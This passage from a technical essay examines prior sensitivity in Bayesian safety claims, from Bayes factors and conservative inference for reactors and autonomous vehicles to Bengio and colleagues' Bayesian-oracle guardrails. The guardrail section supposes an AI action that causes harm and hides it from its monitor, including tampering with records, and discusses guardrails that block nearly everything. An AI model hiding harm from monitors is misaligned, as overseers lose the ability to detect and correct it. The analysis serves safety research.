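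The average weight provides a check on the first row. The new prior doubles the density above −5 and removes everything below. The reported effective sample size implies that 41% of the original draws lie above −5, so the average weight is 2 × 0.41 = 0.82, and the marginal likelihood should change by that factor. That lowers its logarithm by 0.20, and the resampled estimate is lower by 0.19.

An analyst may instead want a continuous curve over one hyperparameter, such as the width of a prior. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, published a method for this in April 2026. The analyst first computes the Bayes factor at one reference width. They then fit an extended model in which the width is unknown and has a uniform hyperprior. The posterior density of each width is proportional to the marginal likelihood at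 that width, so

Bayes factor at a new width = Bayes factor at the reference width × (posterior density at the new width ÷ posterior density at the reference width)

In the normal example, the posterior density at a width of 10 standard errors is 9.65 times the density at 100. Multiplying the reference value of 0.228 at 100 by 9.65 gives the 2.2 in the table.

Bartoš and colleagues estimate these densities by averaging ratios of prior densities over the draws, which requires no further evaluations of the likelihood. They tested the method on an experiment about whether smiling makes cartoons seem funnier, for which the exact Bayes factors are known. The estimates stayed within 1% to 2% of the exact values, even at the ends of the range, where a standard smoothed density estimate was off by 10% to 20%. The data favoured the null at every width.

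Bartoš and colleagues' second test used nine experiments that claimed to find precognition. When they averaged over four models, the Bayes factor for a real effect exceeded 100 at almost every prior width. Refitting at ten widths took about 13 minutes, while the new method took less than one. They then averaged over 36 models, most of which allowed for publication bias, and the Bayes factor fell to about 1 or below at every width. Varying the prior width alone had therefore not revealed that the original list of models was inadequate.

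The method works best for one or two hyperparameters, and its estimates become unreliable at widths that the data make very improbable. Any error in the reference Bayes factor shifts the whole curve. For more hyperparameters, Bartoš and colleagues suggest the approach in Franck and Gramacy's *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* (2020), which computes the Bayes factor at selected settings and interpolates between them.

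### A defect, or a correct report?

Vanpaemel (2010), in *Prior sensitivity in theory testing*, considers the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior an attractive feature. In many psychological models, the parameters represent variables that psychologists already have theories about, and a prior can express such a theory. Changing the prior then changes what the model predicts, so the Bayes factor should change too.

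*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) defends the Lindley–Bartlett result similarly, by arguing that a very wide prior amounts to a prediction that z will be enormous. In the normal example, the probability of a z between −2.5 and 2.5 under the alternative is 20% when the prior's standard deviation is 10 standard errors, but only 2% when it is 100. Under the null, it is 99%. The alternative therefore predicts a z of 2.5 less well with the wider prior.

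Kass and Raftery see the need for priors as both good and bad, because priors let analysts include outside information but are hard to set when there is none. They also show that the logarithm of a marginal likelihood is the sum of the model's log scores for predicting each observation from the earlier ones. The Bayes factor therefore compares how well the two models predicted the data, even if neither is true.

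This interpretation also shows that the hazard model's disadvantage under the uniform prior from 0 to 1 comes mostly from early episodes. With that prior, the model gives the first harmless episode a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and the third 3/4. Under the narrower prior, the first probability is already 0.995. After 100 harmless episodes, the probability of the whole sequence is 64 times as high under the narrower prior as under the uniform one. The ratio reaches 99 after 500 episodes and then barely increases.

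Vanpaemel's argument is convincing when someone actually believes the prior. An engineer who expected half of all episodes to end in harm should lose credibility after 1,000 harmless ones. But if the developer chose the uniform prior for convenience, the hazard model's low probability results from a wrong prediction that nobody meant to make.

Default priors still require a choice of scale. This is true even of the Cauchy prior that Jeffreys proposed, whose heavy tails make large effects less surprising. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* examines four Bayes factors with their recommended default scales and finds that they are usually biased for or against the null. It also finds that Bayes factors for informative hypotheses, such as a claim about the direction of an effect, do not depend on the scale. In the normal example, the Bayes factor for a positive mean over a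 negative one is 155 under the narrower prior and 160 under the prior ten times as wide.

Earlier data can sometimes justify a particular prior width. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that build priors from previous studies and give less weight to studies that disagree with the new data.

### Partial Bayes factors and stacking

Since a wide prior mainly worsens a model's predictions of the first observations, one remedy is to leave those observations out of the comparison. A partial Bayes factor uses part of the data as a training sample to update each model's prior, then compares the models on the rest. Stacking drops the marginal likelihood and instead weights the models so that their weighted average best predicts each observation from all the others. The table shows the results of both methods for the developer's two models, with the wide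 prior's result first in each pair.

| Method | Weight on the hazard model | Chance of any harm in the next 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayes factor | 0.1%, 9.1% | 0.05%, 4.5% |
| Partial, first 100 episodes for training | 9.2%, 13.7% | 4.6%, 6.8% |
| Partial, first 500 episodes for training | 33.4%, 33.5% | 16.7%, 16.7% |
| Stacking | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

With 500 training episodes, the choice of prior no longer matters, but the result of the model comparison depends heavily on the size of the training sample. Half of the data is also not used to compare the models.

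The choice of training sample can matter too. O'Hagan illustrates this by testing whether the rescaled mean of 15 measurements by Darwin, which include several outliers, is 1. With a single observation for training, the Bayes factor in favour of a mean of 1 ranges from 3.85 to 48,968, depending on which observation is used. Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor averages over the possible training samples, but different ways of averaging give 6.6, 21 and 3,364.

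O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor uses a fraction b of all the information for training, so the analyst doesn't have to choose particular observations. It divides each model's marginal likelihood by the prior average of the likelihood raised to a small power b. If the normal example has 100 observations, b = 0.1 gives 5.5 to 1 against the null under the narrower prior and 5.3 to 1 under the wider one. The smallest value O'Hagan suggests, b = 0.01, gives 3.1 to 1 and 2.2 to 1. A larger b makes the result less sensitive to the prior but the models harder to tell apart. O'Hagan acknowledges that the result is not a genuine Bayes factor and that the analyst has to recalculate it from scratch when new data arrive.

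Kass and Raftery discuss the Schwarz criterion, or BIC, which needs no explicit prior. For the same 100 observations, it gives 2.3 to 1 against the null. This is close to the 2.2 to 1 under the narrower prior because BIC approximates the Bayes factor under a prior that carries as much information as one observation. Its error in approximating the Bayes factor under any other prior does not disappear in large samples.

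Stacking has the most serious drawback for the developer. After 999 harmless episodes, the safeguard model gives another harmless episode a probability of 1, and the hazard model gives it 0.999 under either prior. Stacking weights the models to best predict the record, so it puts all the weight on the safeguard model whichever prior is used. It would do the same after ten harmless episodes, when the test had barely begun to rule out a dangerous harm rate.

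## How much failure-free testing supports a safety claim under the worst acceptable prior?

An assessor of a safety-critical system seldom has evidence for a complete prior, but may have evidence for one or two statements about it, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those statements and finds the worst-case prior, which is the one least favourable to the safety claim among all the priors that agree with them. If the claim reaches the required confidence under that prior, it does so under all the others too.

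The method grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount that experts could not agree that the software in the reactor's main protection system would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). A review of the plant's safety case then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, and the regulators approved the system on that basis. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the stronger figure made it safe to treat the weaker one as true.

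Bishop and colleagues asked whether probability theory can justify this. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y. Before any tests, the worst-case prior puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy, so an assessor who wants to treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as true needs 99.91% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000. Successful demands quickly lower the worst-case chance of failure because they rule out high failure rates. The table shows this chance for the next demand when the assessor starts with 99% confidence in a rate of at most 0.0005.

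| Failure-free demands | No stated chance of faultless software | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0104 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00052 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00042 | 0.00003 |

The values in the first results column never fall below 0.0005, however long the test. Bishop and colleagues concede that a real expert might find this too conservative. They suggest that the expert also state a probability that the software has no faults at all. They expect experts to be more comfortable judging this probability, for instance from a simple design and formal verification, than the probability of an extremely small failure rate.

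### The worst-case prior for 1,000 harmless episodes

Suppose the developer in the running example can justify only one statement, that the harm rate is at most 0.0001 with probability c. As with contaminated priors, the worst case concentrates probability at single points. The probability c can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.0001, and it gains least from a harmless record at 0.0001. The remaining 1 − c can lie anywhere above that and, like the contamination, does most damage just above 0.003. The worst-case confidence that the harm rate is below the limit is therefore

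c × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ (c × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + (1 − c) × 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰)

The two likelihoods are 0.905 and 0.0496, so the test multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 18.3. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The developer therefore needs prior odds of at least 1.04 to 1, so c must be at least 0.51.

| Prior confidence c in a rate of at most 0.0001 | Worst-case confidence after 1,000 harmless episodes | Harmless episodes needed for 95% |
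|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.994 | 258 |
| 0.5 | 0.948 | 1,014 |
| 0.1 | 0.670 | 1,771 |
| 0.01 | 0.156 | 2,596 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 4,185 |

The last row uses the probability that the uniform prior assigns to rates up to 0.0001. Confidence in the claim is 95% under the uniform prior, but only 0.2% under a worst-case prior that agrees with it on this one probability. The uniform prior gives high confidence because it puts nearly all its weight on rates that the test rules out.

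The design goal matters less than c. If the goal were a harm rate of exactly zero instead of 0.0001, the required c would fall only from 0.51 to 0.485. A goal of 0.001 would raise it to 0.72. All these figures assume independent episodes. Salako and Zhao showed that if the developer allows any chance that outcomes are positively correlated, worst-case confidence can eventually fall as harmless episodes accumulate.

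### 4,602 demands or 46,861

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and gives each one a probability. The target quantity is the probability that the software will handle the next m demands without failure. For k past successes and r past failures, it equals

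E[xʳ(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] ÷ E[xʳ(1 − x)ᵏ]

where x is the failure rate and both averages are over the prior. Minimising such a ratio is called fractional optimisation. Salako and Muhammad prove that for any prior, another with a single point in each interval gives the same ratio. The search over all priors then becomes a search for one location per interval.

If the software has not failed, a single rate y* determines where the worst prior puts the probability in each interval. The probability goes at the upper end of intervals below y*, at the lower end of intervals above y*, and at y* itself in the interval that contains it. Rates much lower than y* make future failures too unlikely to hurt the claim, while much higher rates fit the failure-free record too poorly. Because y* and the minimum depend on each other, a computer recalculates each in turn until both settle. This converged quickly in every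 case that Salako and Muhammad checked, but they have not proved that it always will.

Salako and Muhammad compare their worst-case prior with the uniform prior in an established calculation by Littlewood and Wright. For a 99.01% probability that the next 46 demands succeed, the uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without failure. Salako and Muhammad keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure probability per demand: 0 to 0.000001, 0.000001 to 0.0001, and 0.0001 to 1. The worst-case prior with these same probabilities requires 46,861 demands without failure.

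| Failures in the test | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst-case prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 5.3 |

Both priors give 99.99% probability to failure rates above 0.0001. The uniform prior spreads that probability up to a rate of 1, so a few thousand successes eliminate most of it. With no failures, the worst-case prior puts all of it at about 0.00024, a rate that takes far more successes to rule out. The tenfold difference therefore comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the three intervals. If the assessor could justify the uniform prior's probabilities for more and narrower intervals, the worst-case answer would approach 4,602.

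### When one failure is enough to sink the claim

Suppose c is 0.9 in the running example and one episode ends in harm. The worst-case prior now puts that 0.9 probability on a harm rate of exactly zero. The harmful episode rules out that rate, so confidence in the claim is zero and no number of later harmless episodes can raise it.

The developer can avoid this by justifying a floor below which the harm rate cannot lie. With a floor of one in a million, the worst-case confidence after 1,000 episodes, one of them harmful, is 5.7%, and reaching 95% would take about 2,900 episodes in total. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, reaching 95% would take about 9,800. The required number grows only logarithmically as the floor shrinks, so having some floor matters much more than its exact value.

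Salako and Muhammad find the same effect for future demands. With only two intervals, the worst-case prior places all of the lower interval's probability on a failure probability of zero, which the observed failure rules out. The remaining probability sits at one point in the upper interval, and that point can be arbitrarily close to certain failure because no other value is left to explain the successes.

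A third interval prevents this, but only up to a limit. If the middle interval ends at y₂, then after a failure the worst-case probability of m future successes cannot exceed (1 − y₂)ᵐ. No number of successes can support the 46-demand claim if y₂ is above about 0.000216. Salako and Muhammad argue that a confidence of zero is not necessarily too conservative, because it shows which unfavourable conclusions the stated beliefs and the evidence fail to exclude.

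Confidence also depends on how much detail the test log records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log omits the type of failure, a floor on the total failure rate is enough for confidence to recover after a failure. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, the worst-case prior can make false alarms impossible in a good monitor and assign the whole floor to missed dangers, so confidence drops permanently to zero.

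A coarse log can therefore make a conservative analysis look more favorable than it would with the detailed record. Setting a separate floor for each type of failure fixes this. In the running example, two types of harm with a floor of one in two million each would raise the total number of episodes needed from about 2,900 to about 3,250.

### Miles without a fatality

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The research institute RAND used classical statistics to calculate that an autonomous vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

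Zhao and colleagues assume that the manufacturer aims for a rate 100 times lower. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the vehicle achieves this, 69 million miles are enough. With 10% confidence, 476 million are needed. These figures come from the formula in the running example, which gives RAND's figure when the prior confidence is about one half. A worst-case prior can therefore require less testing than a standard method if the assessor has strong evidence from elsewhere.

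Even driving without a fatality cannot support a claim that the rate is below the design goal, because the assessor has not stated how probability is distributed below it. Fatalities also sharply increase the miles required. After one fatality, supporting a claim that the rate is at most 4.12 per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the worst-case prior. The second figure assumes a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile on the rate. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the required distance to about 2.2 billion miles.

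The study also considers a vehicle that moves to a new city or receives an update. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that it is at least as safe in city B, it needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than it drove in A. In the worst case, the vehicle is almost perfect in A but slightly worse than the limit in B. Driving in A without a fatality makes this case more probable, so beyond some point, further miles in A increase the number needed in B.

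A developer who updates a system after testing it faces the same problem. Suppose the old version completed the 1,000 episodes without harm and c was 0.9. To carry the claim over without new tests, the developer needs at least 96.4% confidence that the new version is no worse. If that confidence is 90%, the worst-case confidence in the claim is only 87%.

### Worst for one claim, optimistic for another

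Zhao and colleagues warn that no prior is the worst case for every claim. An assessor who reuses one quantity's worst-case prior for another quantity will get an overly optimistic result. The table shows this for the running example with c = 0.9. In each row, the prior puts the remaining 10% of its probability at the rate that is worst for that row's quantity.

| Target quantity | Location of the other 10% | Worst-case result | Result with the 10% just above 0.003 |
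|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the harm rate is below 0.003 | Just above 0.003 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Expected harm rate | 0.0011 | 0.00014 | 0.00012 |
| Chance of any harm in the next 1,000 episodes | 0.0008 | 11.9% | 10.0% |

The opposite mistake, in which the developer reuses the second row's prior for the original claim, is more serious. That prior puts no probability above the limit, so the confidence would be 100% before any tests.

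### Conservative is not the same as robust

Analysts use robust Bayesian analysis to check whether the target quantity's range over a class of priors is narrow. Conservative inference requires only that the worst value be acceptable, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) treat this as a choice between accepting and rejecting the system.

Whether the choice of prior affects a decision depends on the decision threshold as well as the range of results. With c = 0.5, the confidence in the running example ranges from 94.8% to 100%. Many analysts would call that range narrow, but the claim fails because the lower end is below the required 95%. With c = 0.9, the expected harm rate ranges from 0 to 0.00014. The priors differ completely on whether the system ever causes harm, but the difference does not affect the decision if the developer can tolerate an expected rate of 0.001.

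### A prior that nobody holds

No developer believes that the harm rate is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.003, but Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper says that worst-case priors "do not represent the assessor's beliefs per se". The stated probabilities represent those beliefs, and the worst-case prior shows how little those probabilities imply. The 2026 paper adds that the argument doesn't require the assessor to hold such a prior. It requires only that they could have held it without contradicting anything they had stated, because their doubts after the test would then have been justified.

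This reply justifies treating the result as a lower bound on confidence, but not as a description of how anyone learns from a test. The worst-case prior changes with the data. In the running example, the probability c is 0.0001 until the first harmful episode, then moves to the floor. The 2026 paper acknowledges that nobody could choose such a prior before seeing the results.

An assessor who finds the worst-case prior absurd can exclude it by adding an assumption about the prior, but only if they can defend that assumption with evidence. For example, if the developer can also justify assuming that the prior density never rises as the harm rate increases above 0.0001, the worst-case confidence at c = 0.5 increases from 94.8% to 99.2%, and the claim passes comfortably.

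### Where the prior confidence comes from

The objection that the result depends on c is harder to answer. The 1,000 episodes multiply the odds by 18.3 whatever c is, so a developer with c = 0.52 can make the claim and one with c = 0.50 cannot. Few people could defend choosing one of those values over the other.

Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper recommends formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, such as those used in American nuclear risk assessments, and a sensitivity analysis when several values of c are defensible. Salako and Muhammad do not claim that these methods recover an objectively correct probability. Zhao and colleagues would rely partly on safety subsystems that are simple enough to verify by conventional means, since nobody can yet prove that machine-learning components are designed correctly. They reject falling rates of disengagement (a human driver taking over) as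 evidence of safety, because the latest update may have broken the trend and nobody would notice until the next failure.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, propose checking how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly. In their example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst-case chance of failure on the first demand is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Showing an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce this risk. A track record of similar claims could support a value of c, but only if those claims concerned comparable systems and the systems were observed long enough to reveal mistaken claims.

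## How does the prior enter a bound on harm computed from many world models?

Conservative Bayesian inference finds the worst prior for a single harm rate. An AI system that acts in varied situations needs a probability of harm for each action it considers, and different theories of how the world works can give very different probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates this probability before each action and rejects the action if the risk is too high. In guaranteed safe AI, this guardrail would be the verifier, and the world model would be a posterior over many theories.

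Suppose one of the theories is right, but we don't know which. Averaging their predictions is risky if the correct theory has a low posterior probability. For example, if a theory with 1% of the posterior predicts certain harm and all the others predict none, the average probability of harm is only 1%. The guardrail therefore uses the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory.

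Taking the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories is a form of global sensitivity analysis, because that maximum also bounds the average probability of harm under any weighting of the same theories. But the prior still helps determine which theories are plausible enough to count.

### Keeping the true theory in the set

The bound holds only if the set of plausible theories includes the true one. Let P(j) be the current probability of theory j and Lⱼ(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, with an asterisk for the true theory. After the system observes z, Bayes' rule gives

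1 ÷ (new probability of the true theory) = Σⱼ P(j) Lⱼ(z) ÷ (P* L*(z))

Observation z occurs with probability L*(z), so L*(z) cancels when we average the reciprocal of the true theory's updated probability over the possible observations. Each theory's probabilities for the observations add up to 1, so the average is at most 1/P*. Updating therefore never raises this reciprocal on average.

Ville's inequality then limits how far the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability can rise by chance. The probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose expected price never rises. If the price had more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for that to happen. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability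 therefore never falls below δ times its prior probability, however many observations arrive.

The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined probability cannot exceed 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a posterior probability of at least α. If

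α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true theory. The highest probability of harm over the set is then at least the true probability, for every action at every time. The observations don't have to be independent.

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result that needs no cut-off. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm. However, the prior affects how much data is enough. Suppose the true theory is that the system never causes harm, and the prior makes it 2⁵⁰ times less probable than a theory with a harm rate of 0.003. It then takes about 11,500 harmless episodes just to make the two theories equally probable.

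### How small must the cut-off be?

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.1, α must be below about 0.0001. Many proposals instead use a simplicity prior, which halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the true theory takes 50 bits to describe and has prior probability 2⁻⁵⁰, then with the same δ, α must be below about 10⁻¹⁶.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so the developer has to guess how small the true theory's prior probability might be. The guarantee is sensitive to this guess because it holds with probability at least 1 − α/(prior probability of the true theory). If α is 0.00009, this lower bound is 91% when the prior probability is 1/1,024, 8% when it is ten times smaller, and below zero, which guarantees nothing, when it is 20 times smaller.

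The guarantee also disappears if the prior leaves out the true theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, one in which the coin is biased towards heads and one in which it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior never stops swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If the theories give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, getting 100 more heads than tails in 10,000 tosses, a typical imbalance for a fair coin, favours the first theory by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

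A lower α protects the guarantee but makes the guardrail more cautious. In the running example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories, with harm rates evenly spaced from 0.0005 to 0.9995. After 1,000 harmless episodes, the posterior mean harm rate is 0.0011.

| Cut-off α | Highest harm rate in the set | Guaranteed probability that the set always contains the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | none |
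| 0.01 | 0.0044 | none |
| 0.00009 | 0.0093 | 91% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.036 | over 99.99% |

The extra caution is practical here because harmless episodes are evidence against high harm rates. Lowering the cut-off α from 0.00009 to 10⁻¹⁶, a factor of almost a trillion, only quadruples the number of harmless episodes needed to bring the bound below 0.003, from about 3,160 to about 12,550.

Testing does not help against a theory that fits the existing data perfectly and predicts harm only from the action being considered. Suppose the best theory has nearly all the posterior probability, and a rival adds the exception that this one action causes harm. Under a simplicity prior, an exception that takes 20 bits to describe makes the rival about a million times less probable than the best theory. No data collected before the action can change that ratio. With α at 10⁻¹⁶, the guardrail keeps rivals whose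 exceptions take up to 53 bits, enough to distinguish nine quadrillion possible exceptions. Almost every action will have an exception among these, so the guardrail will block almost everything.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still label harmless actions as harmful. They call limiting this overcaution an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the system harmless behaviour.

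They also prove a bound that is easier to approximate because it doesn't require finding the set. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior probability and its predicted harm, divided by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.1, the division multiplies that product by 10,240. A theory with a posterior probability of 0.001 that predicts harm with certainty would raise the bound to about 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

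### An exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm was described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent could see. A hidden list of the same length determined the rewards. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both lists contained a 1, and individual rewards varied around it with variance 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists was one theory, and the agent began with equal probabilities for all of them.

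The agent chose arms at random but favoured those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which counted as a death. The researchers set the limit near the expected value of the best arm's average reward, so that seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each rejected an arm if its estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a threshold C.

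| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Near zero for small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Average over the posterior | Zero for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Highest in the set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, then falling as early deaths cut episodes short |
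| Highest in the set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because the guardrail rejected almost every arm |
| Bound for independent data | Similar to the set with low α | Similar to the set with low α |

With intermediate values of α, the set-based guardrail performed much like the posterior average, with no clear practical advantage. It sometimes led to more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. Agents also died when the guardrail used the true theory, so an accurate estimate doesn't make a lenient threshold safe. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

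In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly for 10,000 episodes without rejections or deaths, and the researchers checked how often the set-based bound was at least the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. Less dangerous arms accounted for the good overall result, so a developer who checked only the overall frequency would miss the failures on more dangerous arms, which matter most.

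The researchers varied α and C but never the prior. They drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the true theory always had prior probability 1/1,024. The experiment therefore measures how much the agent loses by being cautious when its prior is right. A test of prior sensitivity would draw the hidden list from a different distribution and leave the agent's prior unchanged.

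### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which more data cannot correct the prior. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system's records will show harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at its prior value.

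If the recording fails, the system learns from records that the second, wrong theory predicts correctly and the first does not. The first theory, which describes what the developer cares about, then loses probability on average, perhaps dramatically.

Suppose the theory about actual harm is a million times less probable under the prior than the theory about records, and the system considers an action that would cause harm and hide it from the monitor. The posterior average probability of harm is about one in a million. A guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set would reject the action at α = 10⁻¹⁶ but not at α = 0.00009, because the larger cut-off removes the theory about actual harm. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches zero, the probability that the set contains both theories until the first recording failure approaches 1. If the theory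 about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could avoid its first act of tampering.

Econometricians call a model set-identified if the data leave some quantities undetermined in this way. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig designed the class of priors described earlier for such models. One approach is to keep a single prior on whatever the data can revise and calculate bounds over different priors on the rest.

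A guardrail could do the same by fixing the combined probability of the two theories and varying the split between them. If they have nearly all the posterior probability, the probability of harm from the hidden action ranges from about 0 to about 1. For an ordinary test episode, both theories might predict harm with probability 0.001, so changing the split makes no difference. This makes the guardrail cautious about hiding harm but not about everything, whereas lowering α also admits theories that the data have almost ruled out.

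This approach still requires judgement. A rival theory that predicts harm only from the next action also agrees with the best theory on all past data. If the guardrail considered every way of dividing probability between the two, it would again refuse almost everything. The developer has to decide which distinctions to treat this way, such as the one between recorded and actual harm, and use a prior for the others.

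### The prior in Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would predict the consequences of actions without pursuing goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how to train the system's predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. They assume a broad prior that gives every causal model some probability and favours those with shorter descriptions. They also assume that at least one of those models is correct.

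The guardrail in this design withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far compared with abstaining. It uses the posterior's overall probability of harm, not the highest value over a set of theories, so the prior affects the estimate directly. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.0001 if the system abstains, and one theory predicts certain harm if it releases the prediction. If no data bear on that theory and its description takes 10 bits, releasing the prediction raises the log-odds by 2.4. If the same theory takes 20 bits to describe in another language, the log-odds rise by only 0.01. A guardrail with a limit of 1 would withhold the prediction in the first case and release it in the second.

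The main theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar training losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. Whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on the expected harm from deploying it, calculated under the exact posterior. If the prior gives too little weight to a real hazard and the data don't reveal it, the exact posterior will underestimate the harm, and a harmful predictor will count as safe.

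Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. They treat a prior deliberately designed to produce harmful outcomes as a separate concern. They expect a broad prior to help, because few causal models contain the coordinated mechanisms needed for a difficult harmful plan. If the data did support a model with a malicious agent, they expect the posterior to predict that agent's harms and make the guardrail more cautious. But a low prior weight on coordinated mechanisms also makes a real one harder to detect until there is strong evidence of it.

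The prior also enters Bengio and colleagues' definition of a predictor with no stake in the future. Such a predictor must give the same answers when someone swaps future outcomes in a way that leaves all prior probabilities unchanged. In one example, predictions influence whether a number moves left or right, and a uniform prior over the possible predictions makes the two directions interchangeable. A predictor that pushes the number towards a target on the right then fails the test. If the prior instead gave probability one to the system deploying exactly those predictions, the same predictor could pass. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any such definition must depend on the prior if the exact posterior is to satisfy it. Neither their paper nor the one with the bandit experiment reports how its results change under a different prior.

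## What should follow when a conclusion turns out to be sensitive?

In the running example, P(θ > 0.003) is 0.049 under the uniform prior, but very small changes to the prior or the likelihood raise it above 0.05. This sensitivity does not show which assumptions are right. The developer can correct a prior that nobody meant to use, find out more, act on the worst case, or report that the question is open.

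### Correcting the prior or learning more

An analyst may replace a prior after a sensitivity warning if the prior was informative by accident. In the body fat regression, Kallioinen and colleagues changed the priors because they had never meant the one on the wrist coefficient to be informative. They add that the change might have been inappropriate if the original priors had come from real knowledge. The analyst therefore needs a reason for the new prior that does not depend on the result. The uniform prior has a mean harm rate of one half, which is a reason to replace it. That reason does not justify switching to Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has the same mean and happens to favour the claim.

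Eliciting more knowledge is worthwhile when one judgement removes most of the range. If the developer can defend the view that the prior density never rises with the harm rate, the upper bound under 1% contamination falls from 0.367 to 0.049.

More data help only if they are informative about the assumption that causes the sensitivity. About 220 further harmless episodes would restore the claim for the density-ratio class with factor 2, but they would not show whether the monitor misses harm. To test this, the developer could plant harmful episodes. With a uniform prior on the monitor's detection rate, the claim would hold only if the monitor caught all of about 260 planted episodes.

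### Choosing an action under many priors

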